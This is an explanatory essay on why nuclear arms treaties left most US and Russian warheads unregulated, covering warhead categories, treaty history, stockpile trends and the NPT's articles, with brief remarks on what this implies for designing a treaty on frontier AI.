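# Why nuclear arms treaties left most superpower warheads unregulated, and what that implies for treaties on AI

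## Warheads, launchers and the two kinds of nuclear treaty

Governments use nuclear arms control agreements to limit who may have nuclear weapons, how many and of what type, and whether anyone may test them. The first major agreement, in 1963, committed the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to stopping all nuclear tests except those underground. Later treaties were of two main kinds. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties that limited their own forces, mainly missiles, bombers and, in the later treaties, the long-range warheads deployed on them. None of these agreements capped the total number of warheads that either superpower could own.

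A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave the same gap. The nuclear treaties are an obvious precedent for such a treaty, and how useful they are as a precedent depends on what they limited and what they left unregulated.

### What an arsenal consists of

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it, and a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or truck that fires a missile. Warhead and missile counts can differ greatly because many missiles carry several warheads, each with its own target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that the American Trident submarine missile can carry up to eight warheads and normally carries four or five. The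 land-based Minuteman III can carry three and now carries one. The United States has 400 Minuteman missiles and about 800 warheads for them, so about half of those warheads are in storage. Putting stored warheads back on missiles or bombers that have room for them is known as "uploading".

China has many launchers but relatively few warheads. By the same estimates, in January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but only about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States.

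Nuclear weapons are also classified by range. Strategic weapons, carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, can reach the rival's homeland. Non-strategic (or tactical) weapons have shorter ranges. The United States has about 200 of these, all B61-12 bombs. Russia has far more. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 1,794 in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, but do not claim much confidence in the figure. Nearly every Russian aircraft, ship or short-range missile system that can deliver a non-strategic nuclear weapon can also deliver a conventional one, so counting delivery vehicles would overestimate the number of warheads. Countries do not always agree on which weapons are strategic. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, while the US military calls China's medium- and intermediate-range missiles non-strategic.

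The last distinction is readiness, and most of the argument about treaties depends on it. Deployed warheads are those on missiles and, in most independent estimates, those stored at bomber bases where crews could load them quickly. Reserve warheads are usable but stored away from launchers. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* describes the American reserve as a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises, such as a fault in one warhead type or a sudden worsening of relations with a rival. Deployed and reserve warheads together make up the military stockpile. The total inventory is the stockpile plus retired warheads, which the armed forces have given up but which remain largely intact until technicians dismantle them.

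Retired warheads are destroyed slowly. The United States dismantled only 184 warheads in 2020, and the parts remain even after a warhead is dismantled. Nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from old American weapons are stored at the Pantex plant in Texas.

The table's estimates for January 2026 come from Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI chapter and from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington.

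| | Deployed, strategic | Deployed, non-strategic | Reserve | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,670 | about 100 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 0 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | – | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |

These figures are less exact than they look. The American figure is the most reliable, because the US government declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023 and analysts have only had to adjust for retirements since. The Russian figure can be partly checked against an estimate from US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. In March 2026 it put the Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, the first such disclosure by Washington in more than three decades. But Kristensen and colleagues then raised their own estimate of Russia's non-strategic weapons to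 bring it nearer that total, so the 4,400 and 4,600 figures are not independent. The SIPRI and FAS figures are not independent either, because largely the same people produce both.

China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that they can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to new missile silos, some of which may not yet hold armed missiles. They still estimate 620, assuming that China has produced many of the warheads before the missiles.

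### Why published totals of deployed warheads differ

SIPRI counts 4,012 deployed warheads worldwide, while FAS counts 3,912. They differ because SIPRI includes the 100 American bombs at air bases in Europe and FAS lists them separately. For the same reason, some sources give the United States 1,770 deployed warheads and others give it 1,670.

There is a larger difference between these estimates and the official numbers that the two governments exchanged under New START, the last treaty to limit their strategic forces. *Nuclear Weapons*, a reference page by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, gives the last declarations as 1,419 warheads for the United States (March 2023) and 1,549 for Russia (September 2022). New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not count weapons stored in bunkers at bomber bases. The independent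 estimates include those weapons.

The two methods can be reconciled almost exactly for the United States. It has about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and normally deploys about 50 bombers. The treaty counts each bomber as one warhead, which gives a total of 1,420, against a declared 1,419. The match is a little lucky, because the two figures are nearly three years apart, but it suggests that the counting rule explains the gap. The calculation works less well for Russia, where the estimate for missile warheads alone (1,596) exceeds the last declared total. Russia has released no data since September 2022, so nobody outside its government can now say how much of that excess is real.

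### Two families of treaty

The NPT and the superpower treaties impose different obligations on their members. A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons agrees to have none. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps account of the country's nuclear material and inspects its facilities to detect any diversion to weapons, a system known as safeguards. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and sets no numerical limit on their weapons.

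When two armed rivals negotiate a treaty, they assume that both will keep their weapons. Each side accepts a limit so that the other will be limited too. They first have to agree on what to count, which specialists call the unit of account. It could be silos, missiles, bombers or warheads. Then they have to agree on a number. Checking compliance is also harder, because inspectors must look at working military forces whose details both sides have good reasons to conceal.

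The main treaties from 1963 to 2010 are these:

| Signed | Treaty | Parties | What it limited | Status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | US, USSR, UK; over 100 others later | Nuclear tests, except underground | In force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Nearly all states | Spread of nuclear weapons to new states | In force |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | US, USSR | Launchers of strategic missiles | Expired 1977 |
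| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US, USSR | Defences against strategic missiles | Ended 2002, after US withdrawal |
| 1979 | SALT II | US, USSR | Strategic missile launchers and bombers | Never in force |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US, USSR | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range (banned) | Ended 2019, after US withdrawal |
| 1991 | START I | US, USSR | Strategic missiles and bombers, and warheads attributed to them | Expired 2009 |
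| 1993 | START II | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads; multiple-warhead land-based missiles | Never in force |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Most states | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads | Ended 2011 |
| 2010 | New START | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers; launchers | Expired February 2026 |

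The test bans and the ABM Treaty were part of the same diplomacy, but they restricted nuclear explosions and missile defences and did not limit the number of warheads. Two of the agreements on strategic forces never took effect. One of them, START II, would have eliminated land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead, but Russia abandoned it in 2002, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts.

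With New START gone, no treaty limits how many strategic weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. Knox (2026) finds, in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that this was last true before 1972. A few Cold War agreements between the two countries survive, including one of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. These agreements aim to prevent miscalculation and do not restrict arsenals. The NPT remains in force, though Iran may leave. On 12 November 2026, while Iran was still a party, its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

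### Two meanings of "untouched"

The superpowers' arsenals have shrunk enormously, and these treaties left them largely untouched. These statements can both be true, because "untouched" can mean either "not reduced" or "not regulated".

In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world's inventory fell by 83 percent, from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Nearly all of those warheads belonged to the two superpowers, and each superpower's stockpile is now more than 80 percent below its peak. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, and Kristensen and colleagues object to officials who attribute it to current or recent agreements. The decline has since slowed, and it now consists only of dismantling warheads that had already left service. The number available for use is rising again. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military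 stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745, although part of that increase comes from the new estimate for Russia.

"Untouched" can also mean that no treaty limited the total number of warheads, which is true of the superpower treaties. New START went furthest towards counting real warheads, but its ceiling of 1,550 covered only deployed strategic warheads, not reserve or retired ones. The Arms Control Association notes that no treaty limits the number of non-strategic warheads. The earlier agreements on strategic forces did not cap either side's whole stockpile either. The NPT is the only treaty in the table that sets a total, which is zero for states other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

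The January 2026 estimates show how much this left out, since New START had a few weeks still to run. Its rules counted warheads on ballistic missiles one by one. The United States had about 1,370 of those in a stockpile of 3,700, and Russia about 1,596 in a stockpile of 4,400. That is 37 and 36 percent. Apart from the one warhead attributed to each bomber, nearly two-thirds of each country's usable warheads fell outside the treaty's count. (The Russian figure is slightly over the ceiling of 1,550. This may be no more than the error in the estimate, as Kristensen and colleagues also judge that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits.)

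So the treaties coincided with a very large reduction and yet gave neither government a legal duty to keep its total below any figure. Whether that was a failure depends on what negotiators could have obtained instead, and five choices in the design of a treaty do most to settle how much of an arsenal it reaches:

- whom it binds: states without the weapon, two rivals that have it, or everyone able to build it;
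- what it counts, whether launchers, missiles, deployed warheads or all warheads;
- how high it sets the ceiling, and in particular whether the ceiling is below what the parties already have;
- what inspectors can check, on site or from satellites;
- how the limits end, whether by expiry, withdrawal or replacement.

Drafters of a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the few developers that build them, would have to make the same five choices. The treaty could count chips or computation. The choices affect one another. For example, satellites can see missile silos but not warheads stored in bunkers, so a government that refuses to admit foreign inspectors limits what a treaty can count.

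## How the stockpiles rose and fell

The United States government has released the size of its military stockpile for every year from 1945 to 2023. According to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen 88 percent, to 3,748, by September 2023. Moscow has never released a comparable series, so only the American figures are exact enough to compare with treaty dates year by year. Each American figure is for the end of the fiscal year, which was 30 June until 1976 and has been 30 September since.

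| Fiscal years | Treaty position | Stockpile at start | Stockpile at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1977 | SALT I signed and in force | 26,516 | 25,542 | −4% |
| 1991–1993 | START I signed but not in force | 19,008 | 11,511 | −39% |
| 1994–2001 | START I in force and carried out | 10,979 | 10,526 | −4% |
| 2003–2007 | START I and SORT both in force | 10,027 | 5,709 | −43% |
| 2010–2018 | New START signed and carried out | 5,066 | 3,785 | −25% |

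Washington and Moscow signed SALT I in May 1972. The agreement limited missile launchers, so building more warheads did not violate it. Over the next two years the American stockpile grew by about 2,000 warheads, to 28,537, and when the agreement expired in 1977 the total was only slightly lower than in 1972. START I took effect in December 1994, and the two sides finished carrying it out seven years later. Over those seven years the American stockpile fell by 453 warheads, though it rose by 107 in 1996.

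The US stockpile fell most steeply in 1991–1993 and 2003–2007. Those six years account for 77 percent of the net reduction between 1991 and 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* likewise reports that most of the decline since the Cold War happened under George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, and that it has been slow since 2008.

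During the New START years, the US stockpile shrank by a quarter, with more than half of that reduction coming in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. It rose by 20 warheads in 2019 and by 55 in 2022, while the treaty was still in force. The US government did not explain the 2019 increase. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that it could reflect production of a new low-yield warhead for the Trident missile, or the return of some retired warheads to service.

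The stockpile could also fall without a treaty. Between 1967 and 1970 it shrank by more than 5,000 warheads, before any agreement limited American strategic forces. A change in bomb design may have been part of the reason. Norris and Cochran (1997) explain in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), that early bombs could explode at only one strength, so war planners wanted several kinds for each bomber. From the 1960s, bombs with adjustable yields let a smaller number cover the same targets. Total explosive power fell even faster than the number of warheads, from 20,491 megatons in 1960 to 8,532 in 1972 by their estimate.

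### Warheads that left the count but still existed

The official stockpile excludes retired warheads, so a warhead can drop out of the count many years before anyone dismantles it. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Announces (Secret) Nuclear Weapons Cuts* calls this bookkeeping, because ownership passes from the Department of Defense to the Department of Energy while the warhead itself may stay at the same base.

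The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) gives NRDC estimates of 2,330 retired American warheads in 1991, 5,789 in 1993 and 4,916 in 1994. Adding these to the official stockpile gives an estimate of all intact American warheads in each of those years. Later totals can be estimated by starting from the 1994 figure and subtracting the warheads that the Department of Energy dismantled each year, assuming the United States built almost no new ones.

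| Fiscal years | Change in military stockpile | Change in intact warheads (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | −39% | −19% |
| 1994–2001 | −4% | −28% |
| 2003–2007 | −43% | −12% |
| 2010–2018 | −25% | −26% |

The method gives about 7,000 intact warheads for September 2014, fairly close to the total of about 7,200 that official statements imply (4,717 in the stockpile and roughly 2,500 retired).

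The United States dismantled 4,525 warheads between autumn 1994 and autumn 2001, ten times the fall in its stockpile over the same period. START I did not require any of this dismantling. *What's Behind Bush's Nuclear Cuts?* (Norris and Kristensen, 2004) reports that the Pantex plant in Texas spent the 1990s taking apart weapons that the first Bush administration had retired. The dismantling of the later 1990s was therefore mostly the delayed result of decisions made in 1991 and 1992, and its pace depended on how many warheads the plant could handle. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) put the feasible rate at about 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, well below the 5,000 a year that the United States had added at the height of its build-up.

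Dismantling warheads is also a poor sign of disarmament. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States had built more than 66,500 warheads and dismantled almost 59,000, only some 13,000 of them since 1990. It dismantled the other 46,000 or so during the Cold War, when its factories were replacing old designs with new ones. Around 1990, it stopped replacing the warheads it retired.

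The difference between stockpiled and intact warheads misled even specialists. In May 2007 the Federation of American Scientists' *Estimates of the US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile, 2007 and 2012*, a fact sheet written with the NRDC, put the stockpile at about 9,938 warheads. The government was keeping the number secret then, but it later released figures of 7,853 for September 2006 and 5,709 for September 2007, so the estimate was at least 2,000 too high. But it was close to the number of intact warheads, which by the method above was about 10,100 in September 2006 and 9,500 in September 2007. The analysts seem to have known roughly how many warheads existed but not how many had changed owner.

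### The Soviet stockpile

Specialists' estimates of the Soviet stockpile could be off by even more than their estimates of the American one, which could be wrong by thousands of warheads. Estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 11,600 warheads in 1970, 19,000 in 1975 and 30,000 in 1980. Published figures for its peak in 1986 range from about 40,000 to 45,000.

Much of that range comes from whether a count includes retired warheads. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a peak of just over 40,700 and 33,500 for 1990. The Brookings Institution lists a further 4,277 Soviet warheads awaiting dismantlement in 1986, and 3,485 in 1990. Adding them gives almost exactly 45,000 and 37,000, the higher numbers in other tables.

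The agreement between those totals does not make them accurate. The Soviet government disclosed almost nothing about its forces, so Norris and Cochran worked mainly from American documents. American agencies disagreed, partly because their secrecy and counting rules differed and partly because they were rivals. Nobody in the West knew how many warheads each multiple-warhead missile carried, so Norris and Cochran assumed either the most it could carry or the number in the SALT and START rules. They thought it unlikely that every missile was full, and any that weren't would make their estimate too high. They also had no reliable number for Soviet reserve warheads, which could make the estimate too low, and they had many doubts about the tactical weapons.

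The peak is uncertain for another reason. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the Soviet Union and Russia have built some 55,000 warheads since 1949. If 45,000 of them were intact in 1986, the Soviet Union had dismantled at most 10,000 by then, compared with 46,000 for the United States. This is possible, because the Soviet build-up came later, but one of the estimates may well be wrong.

The direction of change is much more certain than the numbers. The Soviet stockpile grew by more than 50% between 1970 and 1975 and by more than 50% again between 1975 and 1980, so SALT I coincided with the fastest part of the build-up. The Soviet Union was fitting multiple warheads to its missiles, which the limits on launchers allowed. Pentagon figures that Norris and Cochran reproduce show Soviet strategic warheads rising from 5,000 to 7,000 between January 1979 and January 1981.

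The decline also began before START I. According to the Carnegie figures, the Soviet stockpile fell by 18 percent between 1986 and 1990. The only agreement eliminating Soviet nuclear missiles at the time was the INF Treaty, which covered one class of ground-launched missile and no warheads.

There is no good yearly series after 1990, because analysts changed their categories. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a set of estimates by Norris and Kristensen republished by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, gives Russia about 4,850 operational warheads and 8,150 "in reserve or awaiting disassembly", with no separate figures for those last two groups. By 2013, Kristensen and Norris estimated that Russia had 4,480 warheads in its stockpile and 4,000 retired. The estimate for January 2026 is 4,400, so Russia's usable stockpile hardly changed for most of the time New START was in force.

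### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ballistic missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He took bombers off alert, along with the intercontinental missiles due to be retired under START I. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar commitments for the Soviet Union, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

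The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were reciprocal but unilateral. Each president announced what his own country would do and hoped that the other would follow, and neither signed anything. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, the Soviet leadership and America's closest allies learned of Bush's plan only hours before he made it public. Bush made only two of his proposals conditional on Soviet reciprocity, the one for talks with Moscow and the one for the formal agreement that became START II.

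The speed mattered because the Soviet Union was breaking up. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Soviet tactical weapons were spread across several republics, and many were small enough to move easily, so the American government worried about who would control them. A treaty could not have dealt with that in time. The START I talks had taken nine years, and the treaty took effect more than three years after it was signed.

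The American stockpile shrank immediately as a result. Official figures put it at 19,008 warheads on 30 September 1991, three days after the speech, and 13,708 a year later. That fall of 5,300 is the largest in any single year of the series. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says the initiatives may have taken 17,000 tactical weapons out of service across both sides, and calls them the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals so far.

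The same informality has drawbacks. The commitments are political, with no legal force, and neither government has the right to inspect the other's compliance. NTI notes that outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether the two countries have kept their promises or intend to keep doing so.

### The American decision of 2004

By 2001 the United States had just over 10,500 warheads in its stockpile but declared only about 6,000 under START I. Much of the difference was in storage. Norris and Kristensen explain that the government had kept these warheads through the 1990s as a hedge against a Russian nuclear revival. The line is flat in the START I years because many of the warheads that crews removed from missiles stayed in the stockpile.

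In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012. Six months later he and Vladimir Putin signed SORT, also called the Moscow Treaty, which set the same range. Neither the announcement nor the treaty settled what would happen to warheads in reserve. A smaller deployed force could even have been a reason to keep more in storage. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, argued in a letter to Congress that reserves become more important as deployed warheads decline. The letter appears in the agency's *Administration Plans Significant Reduction In Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2004).

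Money was a major factor in the decision. The Pentagon wanted to keep nearly all the warheads, if only as a source of tritium, a gas that modern warheads need and that decays within years. The Department of Energy would have had to pay for their upkeep. Norris and Kristensen report that its weapons laboratories preferred to spend the money on designing and producing new weapons. The Arms Control Association confirms that this dispute held up the plan. David Hobson, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee in charge of the budget, doubted that the country could afford both to maintain thousands of old warheads and to rebuild its weapons factories. He withheld funds for certain programmes until the administration delivered a plan.

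The plan Bush approved in May 2004 would cut the stockpile by almost half by 2012. The details were secret, but Norris and Kristensen estimated that it would retire more than 4,000 warheads, including about 1,350 for submarine missiles, 1,000 for air-launched cruise missiles and 1,150 for land-based missiles. Their estimate also included 383 warheads from the ground-launched cruise missiles that the INF Treaty had abolished. The United States had destroyed those missiles by 1991, but by this estimate it still had their warheads in its stockpile thirteen years later. Some were reportedly still waiting for dismantlement in 2021.

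The administration reached its goal in 2007, five years early. It could move quickly because retiring a warhead required little more than transferring ownership. In the four years to September 2007, the stockpile fell by 4,318 warheads, while the government dismantled only 1,284.

Brooks (2004) gave the official reasons in an August speech, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policies and Programs*. The government had concluded that it no longer needed to plan as if Russia were an immediate threat. This had "allowed major reductions" in deployed warheads, which the Moscow Treaty then "codified". He defended the remaining reserve as a hedge and as a source of spares for routine maintenance. The country could no longer produce enough replacements if one type of warhead developed a serious fault, so it kept extra warheads. Brooks argued that restoring the factories would permit a smaller reserve. Norris and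 Kristensen were suspicious of this proposal because the same factories could produce new types of weapon. They also thought that by keeping its numbers secret, the administration had wasted an opportunity to challenge Russia to match them.

### The Soviet collapse and American money

Russia cut its arsenal for a more basic reason. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia inherited weapons that a much larger state had built and that it could not afford to maintain. It brought tactical weapons home from the other republics within months, and the strategic warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan followed. Later, as Kristensen and Norris describe, it replaced ageing Soviet missiles and submarines with fewer new ones. Whenever Russia retired a launcher without replacing it, the warheads assigned to it were left without a launcher.

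In late 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its own budget on helping to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme is usually known by the names of the law's sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In Russia it paid for cutting up missiles, silos, submarines and bombers, and for secure railway wagons, containers and storage for nuclear material. The Russians took the warheads apart themselves, in closed plants.

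Vaynman and Williams credit American aid with bringing the numbers down further after 1990, though they think the cuts could have been much deeper. But the Brookings Institution estimates that the number of Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement rose from 5,394 in 1991 to 12,278 in 1996. Russia was retiring warheads faster than it could take them apart, and it is unlikely to have retired them to get American help with the later stages. The aid more likely affected how safely Russia stored the warheads and how soon it destroyed the launchers. That work also helped Russia meet its START I obligations, so the treaty and the aid reinforced each other.

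American purchases of Russian uranium gave Moscow a direct financial reason to dismantle warheads. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia took highly enriched uranium from its warheads, diluted it to a level suitable only for reactor fuel, and sold it to the United States. By the time the programme ended in 2013, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes. Officials described this as the equivalent of 20,000 warheads, a figure that assumes 25 kilograms of uranium in each and is not a count of warheads destroyed. As with Nunn-Lugar, the money came after Moscow had decided the warheads were surplus. But dilution made that decision much harder to reverse, because the uranium would have to be enriched again before it could be used in a weapon. None of the strategic arms treaties required anything similar.

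### The dispute over what caused the cuts

The dates suggest that the treaties had little to do with the largest reductions, but they cannot prove it. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991, two months before the first withdrawals. Military planners already knew roughly which missiles and bombers the treaty would remove, and had no reason to wait until it took effect before retiring some of the warheads. START I therefore probably caused part of the fall between 1991 and 1993. The official series does not separate strategic from tactical warheads, so it cannot show how large that part was.

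Defenders of the treaties can argue more broadly that the treaties could have caused large cuts in the stockpiles without requiring them. A government that cuts its forces alone risks that its rival will not follow. A treaty reduces that risk, because each side knows the most that the other may deploy and has some means of checking. Each side can then more safely give up weapons that the treaty does not mention.

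The years after 2003 fit this quite well. SORT had no inspections of its own, but those under START I continued until 2009, so the United States halved its stockpile while its inspectors were still visiting Russian bases. Norris and Kristensen trace the 2004 plan to a 1997 summit in Helsinki, where Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to aim for no more than 2,500 strategic warheads each under a future START III. They found that the active American arsenal planned for 2012 differed little from what START II and START III would have allowed, though neither treaty took effect. The negotiations may have shown each government what number the other could accept, and after that the United States needed no binding treaty to move towards it.

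The argument fits 1991 less well. Both sides made their largest cuts then, even though START I inspections had not begun and American inspectors could visit only the Soviet nuclear forces covered by the INF Treaty. The cuts were in tactical weapons, which neither treaty limited as a class.

The rival explanation is that the Cold War ended, both governments found that they had far more warheads than they could use, and the treaties followed. American officials described the cuts of the 2000s this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration attributed them to a changed threat and a review of what nuclear forces were for, with the result "reflected in the Moscow Treaty". This account is useful evidence about the order of events, since Bush announced the numbers before he signed the treaty, but it is weaker evidence about causes. The Bush administration openly disliked long, detailed arms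 treaties, as Norris and Kristensen point out, so it had a motive to present the cuts as its own choice. Its account also leaves out Congress, whose budget pressure had nothing to do with Russia or a treaty.

A better test is to compare weapons that the treaties covered with weapons that they did not. If treaties drove the reductions, strategic warheads should have fallen faster than tactical ones. Instead, the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1997 that tactical warheads had declined much more sharply, and the Department of Energy puts the American reduction in them since September 1991 at more than 90 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because tactical weapons lost most of their purpose when Soviet forces left central Europe and might have fallen faster in any case. The initiatives were also a form of arms control, in which each side watched what the other did. But the comparison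 shows that neither government needed a treaty to make very large cuts.

No treaty limited the size of the British and French arsenals, but both also shrank. Kristensen and Norris estimate that France went from about 540 warheads in 1992 to about 300 in 2013, and that Britain went from a peak of about 500 in the 1970s to 225. Between 1992 and 2013, France cut its arsenal by 44 percent and the United States cut its own by 65 percent. The treaties could explain the larger American cut, but it could equally be that the United States had more warheads to spare.

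Better relations between governments were not enough either. SALT I came at the high point of détente, the relaxation of tension in the early 1970s, yet the Soviet stockpile kept growing rapidly. The much deeper changes of 1989 to 1991 ended Soviet control of Eastern Europe and then the Soviet Union itself, which removed most of the reasons for having so many weapons.

Political change explains more of the record than the treaties do, particularly for tactical weapons and for Russia. The treaties more plausibly contributed to the American strategic cuts after 2003, where the inspections and the earlier negotiations could both have mattered. Internal records would help settle how much they contributed. If American planners in 2004 lowered the reserve because START I inspections gave them confidence about Russia, their papers should include that reason, but the plan they sent to Congress was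 classified.

START I expired in December 2009, and New START took effect fourteen months later. The American stockpile kept falling slowly during the gap, but both governments expected a replacement, so this was an easy test of whether stockpiles stay low without a treaty. The expiry of New START in February 2026 is a harder test because nothing has replaced it. If predictability made low numbers safe, both sides now have more reason to keep reserve warheads and to put some of them back on missiles. But relations between Washington and Moscow had broken down years before the treaty expired, so a rise in the stockpiles could result from either the loss of the treaty or the poor relations. The published American figures so far end in September 2023, before the treaty expired.

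## Which states the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds

Since New START expired, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been the only treaty in force that gives Washington and Moscow any duty concerning the size of their arsenals, and it only requires them to negotiate. The NPT is much stricter with members that have no nuclear weapons, which must not acquire any and must let inspectors check. The two superpowers wrote the first drafts and wanted the treaty to treat the two groups differently.

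### What the articles require

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country has to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. The fixed date keeps the privileged group small, but the treaty has no category for countries that build nuclear weapons later. A non-proliferation treaty for AI would have the same problem.

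Changing the date would require an amendment. Under Article VIII, a majority of members must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the time. Each of the five can therefore veto any attempt to add a warhead limit to the treaty.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members | Who checks |
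|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them | Must not make, acquire or seek help in making nuclear weapons | IAEA, for states without weapons |
| III | May export nuclear material to states without weapons only under safeguards | Same, and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | IAEA |
| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and must help others to it | Same | Nobody |
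| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Same | Nobody |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | Same | Nobody, though the UN Security Council receives the notice |

Articles I and II forbid the spread of nuclear weapons but do not limit existing arsenals, so a nuclear-weapon state could double its stockpile without breaking either. The ban on transfers covers control of a weapon as well as the weapon itself, which has caused a long argument about the 100 or so American bombs at European air bases. Defenders usually argue that American troops keep control of the bombs in peacetime. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that several Western European governments were still defending these arrangements at the treaty's latest review conference.

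Article III requires safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, but only in members without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors and have no duty to open others. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so a member can come fairly close to a weapon without breaking the treaty, provided that it accepts safeguards and stops before making one.

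Article VI is the only article on disarmament. Members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race and to disarm. The article sets no warhead limits and doesn't provide for inspections. Its only deadline is "an early date", which applies to ending the arms race. The article applies to all members, not just the five nuclear-weapon states. Scott Sagan, in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without nuclear weapons therefore share the duty, which they could meet by negotiating over international control of the nuclear fuel cycle.

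The preamble is more ambitious and mentions "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles". This is as close as Washington and Moscow have come in any treaty to covering every warhead they own. But a preamble states aims without creating duties of its own, and this one leaves the liquidation to a future treaty on general and complete disarmament.

### How Article VI came to be so weak

The main negotiations took place in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which Washington and Moscow had set up in 1961. A US State Department history lists five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France refused to take its seat because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise, and China had no seat. Two of the five countries that the treaty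 would recognize as nuclear-weapon states therefore took no part in these talks, and neither joined the treaty until 1992.

The superpowers' first identical drafts contained nothing like Article VI, according to a Chatham House paper on the negotiations. Sagan explains that both governments preferred a simpler treaty that would not suffer if other disarmament talks failed. Christopher Ford, a former American official, gives a similar reason in *Evaluating the NPT*, on his website New Paradigms Forum. He says the superpowers and some other governments feared that making non-proliferation and disarmament conditional on each other would block both. He writes that by 1965 at the latest, negotiators understood that the treaty would not require specific disarmament steps.

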